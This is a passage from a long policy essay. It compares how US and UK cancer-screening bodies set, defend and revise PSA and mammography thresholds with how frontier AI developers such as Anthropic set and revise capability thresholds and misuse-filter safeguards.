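The treatment formula works best when H and B affect the same person. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease, so two men with the same PSA level can rightly make different choices. With AI, a safeguard mostly benefits strangers. A developer that counted all of H but only a hundredth of B would reduce a B-to-H ratio of 10,000 to 100 and raise the cut-off from 0.01 to 1 percent. It could do this without being dishonest if it considered only the losses in its own accounts.

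This is a strong reason for someone other than the developer to set an absolute limit. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. They also note that regulators can build fairness into limits. American rules for oil and gas facilities, for example, set stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. A pure tradeoff analysis could approve a large risk to a few people because many others would benefit a little, and a limit on individual risk would prevent that.

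Marginal risk is the hardest standard to justify by consent, because people who never agreed to a risk from one company do not agree to it when a second company imposes it too. But a pause also affects people who were never asked. A patient who would have benefited from a drug discovered with the delayed model did not agree to the delay, though that loss is harder to trace to anyone's decision. Graded responses are better for these patients than a pause, because most of them would keep most of the benefit.

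British safety regulation combines limits and tradeoffs, and other countries have adopted its approach. No benefit justifies a risk above an upper limit, and the operator needs no further measures if the risk is below a lower one. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, a test deliberately weighted towards safety. Critics call the standard vague and say it can stifle innovation.

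For AI, this seems a better structure than a limit or a tradeoff alone, with marginal risk used only to estimate how much a safeguard would achieve. It would be hard to apply, though, because the middle range is narrow compared with the uncertainty in risk estimates. The two British nuclear limits differ by a factor of 100, so an estimate of 1 in 100,000 that could be off by a factor of ten in either direction spans the whole range between them. Current estimates of AI risk are probably less certain than that, so a regulator using them often couldn't tell which of the three rules applied.

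## Public comment, conflicts of interest and backlash

People who set a cut-off have to defend it to others who would have set a different one. The Task Force's two most heated disputes were in 2009, over mammography for women in their 40s, and in 2012, over the PSA test. In both, some critics found real mistakes, and others accused the panel of things it had not done. Anthropic faced a smaller dispute of the same kind in February 2026, when it rewrote its frontier safety policy.

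### The mammography dispute of 2009

The Task Force settled the wording of its new mammography advice in mid-2008 and published it on 16 November 2009, while Congress was debating the Affordable Care Act. For women aged 40 to 49, the Task Force first recommended against routine screening, then said that starting before 50 should be an individual decision, based partly on how each woman valued the benefits and harms. It believed that screening had a small benefit for women in their 40s, but many people took the opening words to mean that these women shouldn't have mammograms.

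Republicans presented the Task Force's advice as a preview of health care under the Democrats' plan, according to The Washington Times (2009). Within days Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius told women to "keep doing what you have been doing for years", which the newspaper reported as a rejection of the advice. AuntMinnie's *HHS states support for younger mammo screening* quotes the rest of her sentence, in which she urged each woman to talk to her doctor and "make the decision that is right for you", which was almost what the Task Force had recommended.

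Insurance was a more serious worry. The American College of Radiology warned that the Senate bill would require insurers to cover only services with a high enough grade, which excluded mammograms for women in their 40s (Imaging Technology News, 2009). But The Gray Sheet's *Mammography pushback continues* noted that nothing in the bills would require insurers to restrict coverage. Both statements were accurate, because the bill set a minimum and insurers could cover more. Most already covered mammograms from age 40, usually with a charge, according to Robertson's FactCheck.org article *Mammography and the ACA, Redux* (2015). Women in their 40s were therefore unlikely to lose access to the test, but they stood to miss out on free mammograms, and even a small charge discourages some people.

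On 2 December the panel's chair, Ned Calonge, told a House subcommittee that its communication about women in their 40s "was poor", according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Senate OKs mammo mandate; preventive services chief says message was distorted*. He said that many women, perhaps most, would decide to start screening at 40, and that the panel supported them. He also denied that the panel had been trying to save money, saying it had not considered cost and had settled the wording before the 2008 election. Two days later the members voted unanimously to change the wording to clarify what the panel's web page calls "their original and continued intent". They dropped the opening phrase and kept the C grade.

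The Senate had already voted 61 to 39, on 3 December, for an amendment by Barbara Mikulski and Olympia Snowe that created a second route to free coverage for women's preventive care, through guidelines from another federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration. The same day it accepted, without a vote, an amendment by David Vitter that required officials to treat as current the Task Force's most recent breast screening recommendations "other than those issued in or around November 2009". The House voted 426 to 0 for a resolution that insurers shouldn't use the new guidelines to deny coverage, according to Imaging Technology News' *Mammograms at 40 Likely Covered in Healthcare Overhaul*.

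Both Senate amendments became law in March 2010. Insurers had to follow the 2002 recommendation, which started screening at age 40, instead of its 2009 replacement. Vitter then demanded that the health department remove every reference to the 2009 advice from its materials (Imaging Technology News, 2010).

### An exception that outlasted the dispute

Vitter's amendment excluded only the 2009 advice, so the next recommendation would have applied. In 2015 the Task Force published a draft nearly identical to the 2009 version, and 62 lawmakers wrote to the health department in protest. That December, weeks before the final version came out, Congress ordered officials to use the advice last issued before 2009. Two academics, Lawrence Gostin and Kenneth Lin, objected that this forced insurers to follow "outdated scientific guidance", according to Imaging Technology News (2016). Congress kept renewing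 the order. FORCE, a patient group for people with a hereditary risk of cancer, counted four spending bills that extended it, the last until January 2023.

Sources disagree about whether the order still applies. The health insurer HMAA's *ACA USPSTF Recommendations List* (2025) says the health department now uses the 2024 recommendation. *The Role of Federal Guidelines in Breast and Cervical Cancer Screening Coverage* (2026), from the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm, ACS CAN, says Congress still requires the older one. The answer makes little difference to most women. Under the 2024 grade, insurers must cover a mammogram every two years for women aged 40 to 74, and the guidelines introduced by Mikulski's amendment allow yearly ones.

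Mikulski's approach was better than Vitter's. Congress may reasonably want mammograms to be free from age 40 whatever grade the panel gives them, for instance to keep money out of a close decision, and it can defend that choice openly. Vitter's amendment kept coverage tied to scientific advice but fixed by law which advice counted. For years insurers followed an assessment of the evidence that the panel had replaced, and nobody in Congress had to argue that the old assessment was more accurate.

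According to Robertson, Doug Campos-Outcalt and Steven Woolf, a former Task Force member, warned in 2013 that tying coverage to grades exposed the panel to political pressure. They wanted the panel to assess the evidence and leave coverage to policymakers, who have other things to consider.

### The PSA dispute of 2012

In October 2011 the Task Force published a draft that gave PSA screening a D, the grade that tells doctors to discourage a test. It made the grade final in May 2012, after a period for public comment. Urologists objected to the judgement itself, and this time nobody had misread the wording. They argued that the trials had not run long enough, that too many men in the American trial's control group had taken PSA tests, and that the panel did not include a urologist.

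The objection about time proved right, because the number of deaths prevented in the European trial kept growing long after the 10 to 14 years covered by the panel's estimate. Yet the D grade applied equally to men of 55 who could expect to live another 25 years.

The objection about the control group was also right, and the panel could have accepted it without waiting for more data, because the trial's first report had already given the testing rates.

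The lack of a urologist is harder to assess. Shoag, a urologist, drew attention to how many men in the control group had been tested at some point, which suggests that a specialist might have helped the panel interpret the trial. But in 2018 the Task Force raised the grade to a C and described the American trial more accurately, still without a urologist among its members. Specialists can explain the evidence as outside reviewers, which is less risky than giving them a vote because urologists earn money from the biopsies and operations that follow a PSA test.

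Starting in 2012, members of Congress introduced several bills called the USPSTF Transparency and Accountability Act that would have brought specialists into the panel's work, but none passed. Longer follow-up and milder treatment did more than these bills to change the grade.

In both disputes, the complaints that held up were about specific things anyone could check at the time, such as a misleading phrase, a short follow-up or a rate of testing. The weakest complaints were about the panel's motives or relied on individual survivors, who can't tell whether the test saved their lives or overdiagnosed them.

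The 2024 B grade for women in their 40s rests partly on data and models that the panel did not have in 2009, so it doesn't prove that the critics in 2009 were right.

### How the Task Force consults now

In 2009 the panel chose who could review its draft. The reviewers included two radiologists, an oncologist and a breast surgeon, and the American Cancer Society sent written recommendations, so specialists did have a say. The public saw the text only when it was final. The Task Force now consults more openly:

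1. It publishes a draft research plan, listing the questions that the evidence review will try to answer, and invites comments.
2. A separate team of researchers reviews the studies. This team doesn't vote on the grade.
3. The panel publishes a draft recommendation and takes comments from anyone for about a month.
4. It votes on the final version and publishes it with a reply to the main comments.

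The breast screening update that ended in 2016 took more than two years to go through these stages. The draft research plan came out in November 2013 (Avalere Health, *USPSTF Revisits Controversial Mammography Screening Recommendations*), and the draft recommendation followed in April 2015.

Comments seldom change a grade. The main grades in the PSA drafts of 2011 and 2017 and the mammography drafts of 2015 and 2023 all stayed the same in the final versions. The process is still more than a formality because the panel has to answer criticism in writing. When critics argued that the 2023 draft relied too heavily on models, the Task Force published a reply, and readers could see which parts of the criticism it answered. A public draft would probably have exposed the misleading wording of 2009 before it became official advice. Public comment could not have prevented the PSA dispute, because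 the two sides understood each other and still disagreed.

The Task Force also had strict rules on conflicts of interest. It used to ask candidates to sell investments that created a conflict, according to documents obtained by the news site STAT and cited by AcademyHealth, a health policy organisation. Most members worked in primary care and had little to gain from any particular test, so they rarely had to sit out a decision.

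### Political control of the panel since 2025

These procedures give the panel little protection from the health secretary, who appoints its members. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, employers who objected to covering some preventive services, including drugs that prevent HIV infection, argued that Task Force members had so much power that the president had to nominate them and the Senate had to confirm them. The Supreme Court disagreed in June 2025, reasoning that the health secretary supervises the members, can dismiss them at will and can review their recommendations before they take effect. Patients kept their free coverage, but the ruling made clear that the panel had little legal independence.

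The health department called off the panel's July 2025 meeting, a government shutdown prevented the November one, and the next, in March 2026, did not go ahead on time either, according to Reuters. In April Kennedy told a Senate committee that the panel was "lackadaisical and negligent" (Kovac, 2026, *RFK, Jr. is turning his attention to another vital health advisory group*). He said he wanted more specialists, such as oncologists. In May he dismissed the panel's leaders, vice chairs John Wong and Esa Davis (Gleeson, 2026, *Kennedy appoints 8 new US Preventive Services Task Force members*).

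The eight members Kennedy appointed in September include two heart specialists, a gastroenterologist, a radiologist and an expert in health finance. Their appointment partly provided the specialist membership that urologists had wanted in 2012, though none of the eight is a urologist. Critics expected them to politicise and commercialise the panel, according to The Cancer Letter's *Kennedy overhauls “too woke” USPSTF with the appointment of eight members* (2026). In October, 17 senators wrote to Kennedy to question what they saw as a "major break" from the way earlier secretaries chose members. They also raised concerns about how open the application process was, according to Gleeson's *Senators question Kennedy on 'major break' from USPSTF appointment norms* (2026).

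AcademyHealth, whose president has criticised Kennedy's plans, thought that the new members asked good questions at their first meeting in November. It was more worried about decisions that officials had made around the meeting:

- Some members said that health department officials had edited the panel's cervical cancer recommendation, removing references to race and ethnicity among other changes. When members asked for a new round of public comment, they were told that the changes were only editorial.
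- Agency staff invited three outside experts to speak about topics "in the news". All three disclosed that they advised drug companies, and none of their talks came with an independent review of the evidence.
- All 16 members now serve under waivers for conflicts of interest. The agency's director said that it would publish their non-financial conflicts but not their financial ones.

The previous panel drafted the three recommendations on the agenda, so the meeting provided little evidence of how the new members will grade a test. The edits are worrying even if they were minor, because the public can't judge them without comparing the original and final texts.

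### When the developer is also the judge

In cancer screening, different people review the evidence, grade the test and decide what insurers must cover. A frontier AI developer writes the capability threshold and can rewrite it, tests the model, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and pays for the safeguards if it has.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under Anthropic's old policy, reaching a higher threshold could have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. This is a conflict of interest even if everyone at the company is honest. Woolf and Campos-Outcalt had worried about the same problem in medicine, that if a technical judgement automatically costs somebody a lot of money, that person will try to influence it.

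Anthropic responded in version 3 by reducing what it must do when it crosses a threshold. The change makes it easier for the company to be candid but makes the threshold less useful as protection. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI research. Meeting that threshold did not require the company to pause. The declaration is consistent with lower stakes encouraging honesty, but nobody can know what the company would have declared under the old rules.

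### Reactions to version 3

The harshest critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Some said employees had repeatedly assured them that the policy bound the company to stop under certain conditions, and that people had relied on this when choosing where to work. These critics argued that a commitment the company can rewrite at any time is not a commitment. Others pointed out that Anthropic's shareholders stand to gain if it doesn't pause.

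Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, were less hostile. Their initial reaction was "rather negative", mainly because dropping the promise to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would pause, and the old policy had always contained an escape clause, at first only for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic later widened it to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The promise was therefore weaker than many people believed, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting that belief.

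On balance, Williams and Freund thought it better for Anthropic to admit its limits than to keep a commitment it would not follow. They welcomed the new Risk Reports, especially because these cover models that the company uses internally but hasn't released. Their main remaining worry was that the eleven other companies that had adopted similar policies by then might copy the weaker commitments without the additional reporting. They also thought that a company that sees the problem as one of collective action should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since proposed a federal law, which partly answers that criticism.

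Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3, defended it at length. He said he had never expected such policies to produce a voluntary pause, and regretted that the original had seemed like a unilateral promise. He saw the policies as a way to make companies build safeguards sooner and to give lawmakers tested practices to adopt.

In his view, the old policy worked when its targets were difficult but achievable. The requirement to make misuse filters hard to bypass brought together teams that had other priorities, and he believed the filters would have been weaker without it. The requirement to protect models from theft by governments failed because Anthropic could not have met it in time without stopping development, possibly for years. This gave staff a reason to argue about what the rule meant instead of working on the best security they could achieve.

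This is a persuasive argument for changing the targets. Karnofsky also wanted people to judge revisions on their merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad. That request is harder to accept from a company that benefits when it loosens one. The Task Force could more reasonably ask for the same trust in 2009 and 2012, because its members had little to gain from either decision and outsiders could read the trials themselves. Karnofsky answered the charge that Anthropic can revise its policy at any time by noting that he had pushed for version 3 for a year. That was clearly a considerable effort, but it took place inside the company and gave outsiders no formal say.

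### What AI developers could copy now

| Procedure | Anthropic's practice so far | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment on drafts | Private previews for selected people | None serious |
| A published reason for each change | Reasons for the largest changes | None serious |
| Evidence review by a separate team | Outside reviews of some Risk Report sections | Redactions, and access that the company controls |
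| Decision-makers without a financial stake | An outside trust with limited powers | Commercial interest |

Anthropic showed version 3 to some outsiders before publishing it, much as the Task Force did with its 2009 draft. A month of public comment would have added little time to a revision that took a year. Commenters would probably have asked why the new policy no longer mentioned nuclear and radiological weapons or cyber operations. Williams and Freund note that the policy did not explain this change. The comments might also have shown the company how many people had understood the old policy as a promise. A developer may need to close a gap in a filter immediately, so it could tighten a rule first and take comments afterwards, but wait for comments before loosening one.

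Publishing a reason for each change would take even less work. The developer could print the old and new wording side by side and state whether any current model would cross the old threshold but not the new one. This would have been especially useful when Anthropic reworded its higher weapons threshold in May 2026. Having to explain a change can also affect decisions before anyone reads the explanation. According to Karnofsky, after Anthropic published its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, staff who considered changing a filter often pointed out that they would have to justify the change in the next update.

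Outside reviewers need the right to publish their conclusions without the company's approval, including on whether the redacted evidence supports the company's claims. Karnofsky conceded that version 3 should ideally require outside review at a lower capability level. He explained that outside review was still experimental, that Anthropic was already seeking it voluntarily, and that the company had not had time to refine the condition for requiring it.

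Companies need to redact some evidence, such as instructions that would help someone make a weapon, and they have a fair reason to keep research methods from competitors. But secrecy also makes mistakes last longer. Urologists could challenge the Task Force's interpretation of the American PSA trial because the trial's testing rates were public. If a developer makes a similar mistake with redacted evidence, only its own staff and the reviewers it admits can find the mistake. Companies could reduce this problem by admitting several reviewers and letting them publish rounded results. METR's preferred description of Anthropic's acceleration, "roughly two", would have helped competitors hardly any more than the company's "less than two".

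Commercial interest is the hardest obstacle to remove. Anthropic can't ask its founders to sell their shares before each decision, and if everyone with a stake withdrew, few of its leaders would be left to decide. Anthropic could give its outside trust a vote on any change that loosens a threshold. Williams and Freund suggest requiring board approval before Anthropic releases models above a certain capability level. Either step would help, but the trustees and directors would still depend on the company for most of their information.

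A public body could set thresholds without a commercial interest, though the Task Force's recent history shows how much would depend on who appoints its members. In the United States, the *Braidwood* ruling also means that if the body's findings automatically bind companies, its members will probably need either supervision by a political appointee or confirmation by the Senate. An advisory panel would avoid this requirement. It could publish its judgement on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the law could require the developer to reply in public within a fixed time. The developer would still make the decision, but it would have to explain any disagreement with a panel that had seen the same evidence and held no shares in the company.

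## Checking the results and revising the rule

After the Task Force advised against PSA testing in 2012, American doctors tested fewer men and found fewer prostate cancers. Over the next few years, they also found more cancers that had already spread. Critics blame the advice for that increase. They are probably partly right, but the increase began early and has other possible causes.

### After the 2012 advice

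The share of American men aged 50 and over who reported PSA screening fell from 40.6 percent in 2008 to 30.8 percent a few years later, according to *Most of patients with localized prostate cancer will be treated*. At the hospital described in *Impact on prostate cancer clinical presentation after non-screening policies*, the yearly number of biopsies also fell, by 45 percent, and a larger share of them found cancer.

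*Trends in Incidence of Metastatic Prostate Cancer in the US* (Desai, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) tracked diagnoses through cancer registries that cover about 28 percent of the population. The table gives yearly rates per 100,000 men aged 45 to 74.

| Diagnoses | 2010 | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prostate cancers | 359 | 257 | 289 |
| Lowest-grade cancers | 167 | 96 | 88 |
| Cancers that had already spread to distant parts of the body | 11.8 | 13.8 | 17.3 |

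The lowest-grade cancers, whose cells look least abnormal, are the most likely to be overdiagnosed. Their rate fell by 79 between 2010 and 2018, while the rate of all diagnoses fell by 70, so the drop was concentrated in the cancers that the panel would have wanted doctors to diagnose less often. But for about every 13 fewer diagnoses, one more man was diagnosed with metastatic cancer.

Among men aged 75 and over, metastatic diagnoses rose from 58 per 100,000 in 2011 to 89 in 2018. Using modelled rates, Desai and colleagues estimated increases of 41 percent for the younger group and 43 percent for the older one. The yearly rates they list rose more, by 46 and 53 percent respectively.

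### How much of the rise the advice explains

Among all men aged 45 to 74, the increase began around 2010, before the panel had published even a draft. This weakens the critics' case but does not refute it. The Task Force had advised against testing men of 75 and over in 2008, and both large trials reported in 2009, so some doctors may already have been testing less. Nearly nine tenths of the increase came after 2012, and rates in this age group began rising in 2012 when the researchers analysed White and Black men separately. Earlier studies had also predicted that advice against screening would eventually lead to more metastatic cancer, according to *Recent decline in prostate cancer incidence in the United States*.

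The speed of the rise is harder to explain. A cancer missed because of a skipped test takes time to spread. When PSA testing first became common, metastatic diagnoses took about three years to start falling, so an increase caused by the 2012 advice should have begun around 2015. The largest yearly jump came between 2015 and 2016, but the rate was already climbing by 2013.

Better scans could account for some of this. If doctors scan more men with more sensitive machines, they find small metastases they would once have missed, so more cancers count as metastatic although the patients are no sicker than before. The median PSA level at diagnosis also rose from 6.0 to 7.0 in the younger group between 2010 and 2018. That seems to favour late diagnosis over better scans, but the median would have risen even without later diagnosis, because doctors were finding fewer small tumours. The registries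 don't record who had been screened, so their data can't show how much of the change comes from better scans. *Geographic disparities and temporal trends in aggressive prostate cancer* adds that rural patients have fewer urologists and face other barriers to timely care.

In 2018 the Task Force calculated from a trial with 13 years of follow-up that screening prevents about three metastatic cancers per 1,000 men. That is about 23 per 100,000 men a year. As a rough estimate, if 10 fewer men in every 100 had tests, the yearly rate would rise by about 2.3 per 100,000, or roughly two fifths of the 5.5 that Desai and colleagues observed. The real share could be lower, because screening's effect builds up slowly, or higher, because American men had tests more often than men in the trial. Some of the fall in testing would also have happened without the advice, once doctors had read the 2009 trial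 reports.

The claim about deaths is weaker. *Association of the USPSTF Grade D Recommendation Against Prostate-Specific Antigen Screening* reports that the death rate from prostate cancer had been falling each year, then levelled off or rose around 2012, while overall cancer mortality showed no such change. Screening takes many years to lower deaths, and stopping it should also take many years to raise them, so a change that coincides with the advice probably had another cause, at least at first.

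None of this shows that the 2012 panel misjudged the balance, since testing less will always miss some dangerous cancers. If the panel had forecast how many when it published its advice, the later figures would have been far easier to interpret.

### The American Cancer Society's 2026 guideline

On 12 November 2026 the American Cancer Society replaced its advice from 2010, under which most men decided about testing with their doctor.

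| Group | Advice |
|---|---|
| Average risk, aged 50–69 | PSA test every two years |
| Black men, aged 45–69 | PSA test every year |
| Other men with a strong family history, aged 45–69 | PSA test every year |
| Other men with one close relative diagnosed at 65 or later, aged 45–69 | PSA test every two years |
| Aged 70–74 | Individual decision about whether to continue |

A strong family history means a father, brother or son diagnosed before 65, or more than one diagnosed at any age. The cut-off for follow-up rises from 3.0 to 6.5 nanograms per millilitre at age 70. A volunteer group of clinicians, epidemiologists, statisticians and patient representatives wrote the guideline. They used a systematic review and a simulation study that the society commissioned to compare screening strategies.

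Doctors must still explain the benefits and harms, but they can now recommend the test. In *The new American Cancer Society prostate cancer screening guideline*, an editorial in the same journal, Carlsson and Cooperberg (2026) call this perhaps the most consequential change. They see little evidence that the right choice depends on a man's preferences. But in the 2012 model of PSA testing, whether screening did more good than harm could depend on how men felt about side effects.

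Both views could be right for their time, because preferences matter less when fewer men have side effects. In the earlier invented example, screening did more harm than good if men valued a year with a side effect at less than about 0.76 of a healthy year. If monitoring spares half of the affected men those side effects, the break-even value falls to about 0.51. Far fewer men would then have a reason to refuse screening, even though the blood test and the number of lives saved are the same.

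### How follow-up care changed the balance

The benefit of screening seen in the European trial had also grown as the trial ran longer. The society cites both this kind of evidence and better follow-up care, but does not say how much each contributed.

Monitoring has probably reduced the harm more than scanning has. In the simulation of European protocols, an MRI scan before biopsy cut overdiagnosis by only 6 percent. Carlsson and Cooperberg report that about 10 percent of American men with low-risk cancers chose monitoring in 2005–2009. They say the share has since risen to 90 percent in the Veterans Affairs health system but still varies widely elsewhere.

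The European trial's final count was 12 extra diagnoses for each death prevented. If all 12 were low-risk cancers, about 11 of the men would have immediate treatment if 10 percent chose monitoring, but only about one would if 90 percent did. This difference shrinks over time because monitoring often ends in treatment. In the British ProtecT trial, 61 percent of monitored men eventually had surgery or radiotherapy. At that rate, about 8 of the 12 would eventually have treatment even if 90 percent first chose monitoring. The figure may be lower for overdiagnosed men, whose tumours are less likely to show signs of progression.

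The guideline is therefore safer in some places than others. A man with a raised PSA faces much less danger from the test at a hospital that monitors nearly all low-risk cancers than he would where the local surgeon still operates on most of them.

Carlsson and Cooperberg think the society should have changed the cut-offs as well. Doctors adopted levels of 3 or 4 at a time when a raised PSA led directly to a biopsy. They argue that a reading near 2 should prompt further checks for a man in his 40s or 50s, now that the next step can be a repeat test or a scan. In a Swedish trial, 47 percent of the significant cancers were found in men with readings between 1.8 and 3.0. They would also test men with low readings less often. In another Swedish study, nearly three quarters of men had a level below 1.0 in their late 40s, and the risk of metastasis for those men over the next 15 years was 0.09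 percent.

The society declined to base the schedule on a first reading in midlife because it found too little evidence that doing so would prevent more deaths. The editorial argues that preventing the same number of deaths with fewer tests and biopsies would be enough of a benefit. That standard is fair, but a lower cut-off would also send more men for follow-up tests, and Cooperberg has received fees from companies that sell them.

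### Why three screening bodies disagree

| | US Task Force, 2018 | American Cancer Society, 2026 | UK National Screening Committee, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-risk men | Individual choice at 55–69; advice against at 70 and over | Every two years at 50–69 | Against screening |
| Black men | No separate grade | Every year at 45–69 | Against for now, pending a trial |
| Men with a family history | No separate grade | Every one or two years at 45–69 | Against, unless they also have a BRCA2 gene variant |

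The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the governments of the four UK nations, recommended a PSA test every two years only for men aged 45 to 61 who have both a harmful BRCA2 variant and a family history of certain cancers, according to its *Minutes published of UK NSC March 2026 meeting* (2026). Its draft had included men with BRCA1 variants, but the committee removed them after geneticists advised that their risk was not high enough. Cancer Research UK reports in *UK NSC recommends prostate cancer screening for men with a BRCA2 gene* (2026) that the government accepted the recommendation for England and expects to start screening in 2027.

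The two American bodies differ largely because the Task Force wrote its advice earlier, with ten fewer years of trial follow-up and when monitoring was less common. The Task Force's update will help show whether newer evidence closes the gap, although its advice could also change because half its members are new.

The UK committee and the American Cancer Society made their decisions only eight months apart, so timing can't explain why they differ. They disagree partly about the care that follows a test. In its November 2025 consultation paper, the UK committee objects that the steps after a positive PSA test can't reliably distinguish aggressive cancers from harmless ones. The American society thinks follow-up has improved enough to do this much better than before. Prostate Cancer Research, a British charity, likewise argues in its *Screening Update* that the committee's decision ignores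 advances in diagnosis.

The bodies also differ over how to act when the evidence is thin. The committee found no strong evidence from large trials on whether screening does more good than harm for Black men. It chose to wait for TRANSFORM, a British trial that began in November 2025 and will invite hundreds of thousands of men, with data expected within three years. The American society recommends yearly tests for Black men now, because their risk is higher. Which approach seems better depends on whether one thinks a health service should invite healthy people only when it can show a benefit, or worries more about the men who will develop cancer during the wait. Prostate Cancer UK takes a middle position in *Closing the gap* (2026), accepting that the evidence can't yet support screening every man at risk but regretting how many the decision leaves out.

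Estimates of how many extra cancers are found per death prevented also differ. For Black men screened every four years from age 50 to 62, the British model predicted 571 extra cancers found and 7 to 11 deaths prevented over 15 years, or 52 to 82 extra cancers per death prevented. The figure in the European trial was 18 at 16 years. The difference may be partly because the model compared screening with usual British care, in which some men already have PSA tests.

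The two bodies probably disagree most about the burden of proof, and least about what the trials found. The committee could test how much the disagreement depends on care by rerunning its model with the Veterans Affairs rate of monitoring. If wider screening then looked worthwhile, the dispute would be about treatment rather than the burden of proof.

### When an AI threshold should move

The American Cancer Society recommended wider testing partly because a positive result now does less harm. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should lower a capability threshold when the safeguard it triggers becomes less burdensome, even if no model has improved.

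In the earlier example, a misuse filter did 50 times as much good on a dangerous model as it did harm on a safe one, so its cut-off was about 2 percent. If engineers reduced both the computing it uses and the requests it wrongly blocks to a tenth, the cut-off would fall to about 0.2 percent. A model with a 1 percent chance of being dangerous would now need the filter.

This has arguably happened already. Anthropic's filters now need far less computing than the first version did, and since August 2026 they have diverted far fewer biology requests. In 2025 the company released Claude Sonnet 4 without the filters it gave Claude Opus 4. The case for that exemption would be weaker today. But capability thresholds depend only on what a model can do, so less burdensome filters don't change them unless somebody rewrites the policy.

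| What changes | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| A safeguard becomes less costly | Lower its threshold |
| A safeguard becomes more effective | Lower its threshold, and consider raising the one for a pause |
| A test becomes more precise | Narrow the safety margin |
| Models score so high that a test no longer separates them | Widen the margin until a better test exists |
| Models improve | Retest them against the same threshold |

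The second row is the easiest to abuse. In the earlier example of graded responses, a pause was worth adding to a half-effective filter if the chance of harm was above about 22 percent. If the filter prevented 90 percent of the 10,000-unit loss, the pause would never be worth adding, because it would prevent at most another 500 units of harm while adding 999 units of loss. A developer can therefore argue against any pause by overrating its filters. Anthropic's eleven-month gap shows how easily a developer could overrate a filter by accident, so only an outside test of the filter should justify raising the threshold for a pause.

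### Decades of follow-up and months of progress

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. At this pace, the time horizon grows from a day's work to two weeks' work in a year. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the increase before 2024 at about threefold a year, so a review schedule that suited the old pace would now be much too slow.

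The estimate comes mostly from software tasks, and a doubling on those tasks doesn't mean that a model has become twice as useful to someone making a weapon. Even so, evidence and advice on cancer screening change much more slowly. The European trial took 23 years to reach its final result, and the Task Force has revised its mammography advice about once every seven years. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months would double 20 times in the six years between the Task Force's D and C grades for PSA testing.

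Anthropic revises its policy quickly enough, but the checking is slow. The policy went through five versions, from 3.0 to 3.4, between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about one every five weeks. METR's review of the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July came out on 5 November, nearly four months later. METR estimates that time horizons can double in that time.

A developer could cope with this by tying reviews to events as well as dates. It might reopen a threshold whenever the computing power a filter needs falls by half, a test stops distinguishing new models from old ones, or a laboratory trial's results come out. Each review should also look back at earlier decisions, because the benefits of loosening a rule appear before the harms, which makes early results misleading. Low-grade prostate cancer diagnoses fell sharply by 2014, while most of the rise in metastatic diagnoses came later.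 Likewise, Anthropic could see at once that its August change spared biologists needless trouble, but an attacker whom the new rules helped might take months or years to do any damage, and perhaps nobody would trace it to the filter.

### Telling learning from loosening

A revision counts as learning if someone with no stake in the outcome would make it on the same evidence. By that standard, either loosening or tightening a rule can be an improvement or a mistake. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a company has learned something, because one that only wants to avoid an expensive safeguard may publish the same new wording.

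It helps to say in advance what kind of evidence may change the rule. British ministers are funding the team behind the prostate screening model to keep it up to date for three more years. *The UK NSC’s prostate cancer screening model will remain open* (UK National Screening Committee, 2026) explains that new evidence must be high-quality, peer-reviewed and publicly available. The team will update routine inputs such as health service costs before any new analysis. The evidence requirements let anyone predict roughly what would change the committee's mind, and they rule out convenient but unpublished findings.

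AI developers can't always wait for peer review, because by the time results come out, newer models may have overtaken the ones tested, as happened with the 2026 laboratory trial of novices. In those cases, review by named outsiders with full access could replace peer review. When the evidence is secret, METR's arrangement with Anthropic offers a minimum standard. Anthropic was allowed to redact METR's report, but METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. Anthropic could let a reviewer publish the same two facts about the evidence for each policy change.

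The direction of past changes is also informative. The Task Force changed its grade for PSA testing from I to D and then to C, and its grade for mammography for women in their 40s from B to C and back to B. If new evidence were equally likely to favour stricter or looser rules, six loosenings in a row would happen by chance only one time in 64. A long run of loosening would be even more suspicious with AI, because more capable models and less costly filters both tend to favour acting sooner.

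Anthropic's recent changes are mixed. Since April, its outside trust has been able to demand a review at any time, which made oversight stricter. The August filter change was based on false positives that the company had measured and users had complained about. That looks like learning, though a full judgement would need the number of dangerous requests that the new rules let through. Version 3.0 is harder to classify. Anthropic had learned that its tests could fail to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, but Karnofsky had never expected a voluntary pause, so that part of the reasoning did not come from experience.

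The May rewording of the higher weapons threshold looks most like loosening, because Anthropic's models might have met the old wording but do not meet the new one. The change may still have been correct, but to show that, Anthropic would need evidence that a model that significantly helps attackers adds little risk as long as it can't replace scarce experts.

A developer that loosens a rule could also commit to checking the results afterwards. With the August filter change, for example, it could publish the number of dangerous requests it expected the new rules to let through each month, have outside experts judge a random sample, and restore the old rules if the true number was much higher.

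## A worked tradeoff analysis for one AI threshold

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might significantly help people with basic technical training to cause mass harm with biological or chemical weapons. That capability is roughly Anthropic's lower weapons threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe much the same danger in their thresholds. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having crossed its threshold even though it lacked definitive evidence, while Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not crossed its own.

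The numbers below are illustrative except where a source is named.

### The options and what each mistake costs

The developer has four options, and each one after the first includes the safeguards before it:

- **No added safeguard.** Anyone can use the model, which has only its ordinary training to refuse harmful requests.
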